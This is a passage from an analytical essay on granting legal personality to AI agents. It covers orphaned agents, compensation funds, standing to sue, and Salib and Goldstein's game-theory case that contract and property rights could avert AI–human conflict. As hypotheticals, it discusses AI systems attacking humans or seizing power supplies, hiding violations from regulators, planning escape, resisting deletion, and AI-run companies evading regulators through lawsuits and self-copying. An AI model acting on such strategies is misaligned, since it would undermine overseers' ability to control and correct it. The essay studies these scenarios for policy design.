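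The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, discussed legal personality for AI in a July 2025 discussion paper. It did so mainly because an AI system might cause harm for which no existing person was liable. It described legal personality as a perhaps radical way to fill such gaps, but made no recommendation and didn't think current systems were advanced enough to justify it. Boddy's plan addresses the same problem more narrowly, since it would offer incorporation only where nobody could identify a principal.

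### Who pays for an orphan, and who switches it off?

Some ownerless agents would never register, so their victims would need another source of money. In Britain, if an uninsured or untraceable driver injures someone, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates the victim from a levy on motor insurers, who pass the cost on to drivers. A levy on registered agents could work the same way. If owners paid $200 a year for each of 100,000 agents, the fund would collect $20 million a year, enough to cover two fires that each caused $10 million in damage.

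A true orphan has no owner who could become less careful because of such a fund. But the fund might encourage people to abandon their agents if they knew that others would pay for the damage. It would therefore need a right to recover its money from anyone later found to have released the agent.

Shutting the agent down is a separate task. The registrar could cancel its registration, but a cloud company would have to suspend its account and a bank would have to freeze its money. Neither has much reason to look for somebody else's abandoned software. A legislature could give a public agency the power to order these steps, and fund the work with a deposit that developers or owners must pay when they launch an agent.

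American states use a similar arrangement for oil and gas wells. A company posts a bond before it drills, and if the company disappears, the state can use the money to plug the well. The bonds have often been too small, and taxpayers have paid the rest. Stopping an agent could cost more than plugging a well, because an agent can move. If it ran on private computers in several countries, the agency would have to find each machine and get help from the local authorities before the agent copied itself elsewhere. Incorporating the agent would not make those machines easier to find.

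## Should an agent be able to sue as well as be sued?

An insurance policy or a compensation fund can pay an agent's victims even if the agent can't sue anybody. The arguments about accountability therefore support, at most, making an agent answerable for harm. Anyone who thinks it should also be able to sue has to show that it could have something of its own to lose, and that leaving its claims to a human would work badly.

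### What could an agent lose?

To have standing in US federal court, a plaintiff must show injury, causation and redressability, but doesn't need to have feelings. If a burglar empties a company's warehouse, the company can sue for the value of the goods even though it felt nothing. An AI agent could also meet the test if a statute let it own money and a supplier cheated it out of $8,000. The agent would have lost money, the supplier would have caused the loss, and a court could order repayment.

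The agent would pass the standing test only because the statute gave it ownership of the money. Under current law the money belongs to the agent's owner, so the injury and the claim are the owner's. The standing test gives no reason to let an agent own property.

An agent without property would find it much harder to show an injury. Suppose a cloud company carelessly deletes an agent halfway through a task. The owner has lost her software, and a lawyer for the agent could argue that the agent had lost the chance to reach its goal. But the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from organisations in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). It held that medical associations opposed to the abortion pill could not challenge the pill's regulation just because they had spent money campaigning against it. Courts do accept some injuries that cost nobody money, such as the spoiling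 of a landscape that the claimant enjoys, but an agent would have to be sentient to enjoy a landscape.

Congress could give agents new rights, such as a right to notice before deletion. But the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a violation of a statute doesn't give a plaintiff standing unless the harm resembles one that American courts have traditionally recognised. An agent would also need a law that let it sue, which the whales and the macaque lacked.

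### The unpaid invoice

Suppose Luna, the agent that runs the San Francisco shop, sells $8,000 of candles to a hotel that never pays. Today Andon Labs would sue the hotel, probably in a state court. If Luna could sue in its own name, somebody would have to instruct a lawyer, because American courts generally don't let companies and other artificial entities represent themselves, although many small claims courts make exceptions.

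Luna could send the lawyer the order, the delivery record and the emails within seconds. But if the hotel offered $5,000 to settle, the lawyer would need a client who could accept. The hotel might worry that Andon Labs would later disown a settlement Luna had accepted. If Andon Labs made the decision instead, the claim would effectively be the company's.

The hotel might also counterclaim for $30,000, saying a faulty candle had burnt its curtains. If Luna had only $2,000, letting it sue separately would let Andon Labs collect any winnings without paying for losses. If a company looks unable to pay the other side's legal costs, English courts can order it to put up security before its claim continues. A similar rule for agents would at least cover the hotel's legal costs.

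If the hotel pays the $8,000 into an account that Andon Labs can empty, Luna's right to sue has changed nothing. That right makes a difference only if Luna can withhold the money from Andon Labs, and so could sue the company for taking it. Few firms would buy an agent on those terms.

An orphaned agent has no owner to collect its debts, so a hotel that bought candles from it might keep them without paying. The agent's victims would also be worse off, because money owed to the agent is among the assets they could claim as its creditors. That is a good reason for somebody to collect the money, but a human trustee could do it, as happens when a company goes bankrupt. Letting the agent itself sue would be justified only if it had some benefit that a trustee couldn't provide.

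### Trade instead of conflict

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue over wrongs such as theft or damage. They think these rights would give the systems a reason to cooperate with people.

The argument concerns future systems that are roughly as capable as humans. Such a system would have goals that partly conflict with ours and would anticipate what people would do. It would have some chance of winning a conflict with humans, but could not be sure of winning without heavy losses. Under current law it would be property, so its owner could delete it, reprogram it or take everything it earned, and the police would help her. A system that wanted to keep pursuing its goals would therefore have a reason to disable humans first, and humans who expected this would have a reason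 to strike before it did.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, "AIs" and "humans". Each can attack the other or leave it alone. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for them in both cases, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back.

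Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect humans to destroy them if they can. A right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose humans gain 5,000 by exploiting AIs that don't fight back, and the right moves 1,500 of that to the AIs. The AIs then do better by obeying than by fighting (1,500 instead of 1,000), and the humans still do better than if they left the AIs alone (3,500 instead of 3,000). But if exploiting the AIs were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would work, because the AIs would need more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000. Humans might also withdraw a right that reduced their gains so much.

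Trade can make both sides richer. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power. Without enforceable contracts, a buyer who already has the vaccine gains by not paying, so the AI won't design it. If the AI can sue for payment, the buyer no longer gains by refusing to pay. In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking.

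Peace still isn't guaranteed, because each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do, whether that is trading or attacking. Salib and Goldstein therefore want lawmakers to grant these rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, to signal that humans intend to cooperate.

The calculation of 1,667 trades has two problems. First, a player who attacks in the model gets 5,000 in total, even if it has already earned thousands from trade. A real attacker would probably keep its earlier earnings, so only future trades would count against attacking. Second, the model leaves out the chance that trade will stop. If there is a 0.1% chance after each trade that it was the last, an AI can expect only 1,000 more trades, worth 3,000, and does better by attacking. The article says that putting less weight on future gains would generally just mean more rounds, but with these numbers no number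 of rounds is enough. The payoffs are only illustrative, and more valuable trades would restore the result. Still, the argument depends on how much trade is worth compared with seizing everything, which nobody knows.

Trade also has to stay worthwhile once AIs can do every job better than people. Salib and Goldstein argue that it can, just as a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour gains by paying an accountant $300 to do her taxes, even if she could do them herself in half an hour, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay humans to look after its servers. But Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy, which humans also need, would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

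They also accept that an AI could use its earnings to become strong enough to win a conflict. They would therefore forbid it to improve itself without human oversight or to invest in weapons or political influence. It would also have to disclose how it used its computing power. They oppose giving AIs a right to privacy or a right to copy themselves. These limits seem necessary, but regulators would have to detect violations by a system with strong reasons to hide them.

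Salib and Goldstein base this argument on strategic agency, meaning that a system has goals, anticipates what others will do and changes its behaviour when its incentives change. Sentience plays no part in the argument, and independent operation isn't quite its basis either. Luna chooses its own stock but threatens nobody, so giving it rights wouldn't prevent a war. A research model that humans watched all day might be a better candidate for rights if it was planning to escape.

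### Companies that sue at machine speed

Hoel and Aguirre predict that humans would lose control if AI had rights, and Hoel argues that rights are by nature a freedom from control. A right that Luna could enforce against Andon Labs would give Luna that freedom, and Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on rights of that kind. But an $8,000 claim against a hotel wouldn't free Luna from control if Andon Labs could still switch Luna off.

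Hoel and Aguirre worry about the "machine corporation", a company that software runs without people. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes their scenario, in which thousands of these companies are registered in the Marshall Islands and do business in America or Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group immediately files court challenges, moves its money to sister companies and creates new ones to hold it. A human competitor that broke the same rules would have to consider prison as well as fines.

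Moving the money requires only the rights to own property and form companies, but the court challenges require a right to sue, and AI makes lawsuits very cheap to bring. Suppose a machine corporation files 10,000 weak claims at $100 each and offers to drop each one for $1,000, which is less than the $3,000 it would cost to defend. If a fifth of the defendants pay, the company spends $1 million and collects $2 million.

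A human-owned company could use the same software to do this, so the danger doesn't come only from AI personhood. A lawyer normally has to sign a company's claim, and a judge can punish a lawyer who signs a baseless one. A legislature that let agents use courts without lawyers would remove that safeguard just as the number of claims was likely to rise.

Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. According to Markovic, they would also register agents with something like number plates, ban AI reasoning that people can't read, and make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability. They admit they don't know how to stop people from taking money to pose as the responsible human. Making that person liable for the company's debts wouldn't be enough if she had no savings, so the rule would also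 have to require insurance.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* disputes that giving AIs rights means losing control of them. It argues that under American law, officials could suspend even an AI with a fundamental right to continued existence, as long as they stored its weights and state so that it could run again. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. An agent that could delay its suspension by suing might do serious damage in the meantime, but American law doesn't always require a hearing before officials act. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago's officials to seize and destroy rotten food and let the owner sue afterwards. A statute on AI agents could likewise allow suspension first and a lawsuit afterwards.

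### Do limited rights grow?

Hoel and Aguirre's prediction that limited rights will grow has a precedent in the history of American corporations. In 1886 Santa Clara County in California was suing the Southern Pacific Railroad for unpaid taxes. The railroad argued that the state taxed it unfairly compared with individuals. It said this violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees every "person" equal protection of the laws. Before the Supreme Court heard argument, the Chief Justice announced that all the judges agreed the amendment covered corporations. The Court then decided the case on a narrower point about fences, so the announcement appears only in the court reporter's notes, but later judges treated it as settled law. Verso Books' *Two Problems with Personhood* calls it perverse to use amendments meant to protect formerly enslaved people in this way.

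Companies later gained other rights. In 1906 the Supreme Court protected them against unreasonable searches, and in 1978 it protected their spending on referendum campaigns. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), it held by five votes to four that the government could not ban companies from spending money independently to support or oppose candidates.

So a legal status that began as a convenience for business did grow, and judges made much of that expansion without a new statute. But it took 124 years to get from *Santa Clara* to *Citizens United*, and companies still can't vote, withhold documents because they are incriminating, or give money directly to candidates for federal office. This history suggests that AI agents with a few rights would gain some more, but not that they would gain all the rights of citizens.

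The majority in *Citizens United* described corporations as associations of citizens, which an agent without members is not. But it also relied on the public's interest in hearing speech whoever the speaker is, and that reasoning could extend to software. Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, report that AI companies are already making a similar argument. After a fourteen-year-old boy killed himself, his mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbot he had talked to for months. The company argued that users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss the case on that ground. The company was defending itself, not claiming rights for the chatbot, but a ruling in its favour would have helped anyone who later claimed such rights.

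The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* predicts that lawyers will argue for AI personhood by analogy with companies, because law develops by analogy. A legislature could make that argument harder by stating in the statute that an agent's powers exist only to compensate people and that the legislature may repeal them at any time. But the statute couldn't bind judges who read the Constitution differently. Even the small package of rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* includes due process, since a right to property means little if officials can take the property without a hearing.

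### Splitting the two powers

Letting people sue an agent without letting it sue anyone wouldn't stop its lawyers from raising constitutional arguments, since the railroad in *Santa Clara* was a defendant. Any fair rule would also have to let somebody defend the agent's fund, or a dishonest claimant could empty it before honest victims made their claims. If the hotel sued Luna over the curtains, the defence should be able to subtract the $8,000 the hotel still owed for the candles. A statute could allow this deduction without allowing a separate claim.

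Legislatures and courts have often separated particular legal powers, although Alexander and colleagues note that the law distinguishes sharply between objects and persons. A creditor can sue a ship even though the ship has no rights, and a child can own a claim that only an adult can bring. Leibo and colleagues could likewise accept an agent that could be held liable for harm but could not sue.

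Another design lets the agent own a claim but requires a human to bring it. Delaware's draft gives that job to the AIC's owner. This works for the hotel's debt, because the owner wants the money, but it fails if the owner has disappeared or took the agent's money herself.

An independent representative would solve both problems, but ten hours of her work on the hotel's debt, at $300 an hour, would cost $3,000 of the $8,000. She could handle many small claims together more cheaply, but a representative responsible for 5,000 agents might approve whatever their software drafted. She should therefore have to sign each claim and pay a penalty for any baseless one.

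For an orphaned agent, the representative could hold any money she collected for the people the agent had harmed, and the agent would never need to control it. Salib and Goldstein's plan requires more, because an AI will keep trading only if it expects to benefit from its contracts. It would have to believe that the representative would sue for it even when the defendant was its own developer. A court could order her to pursue any well-founded claim, but somebody would have to tell the court if she refused. If only the agent knew, it would need at least the power to complain to a judge.
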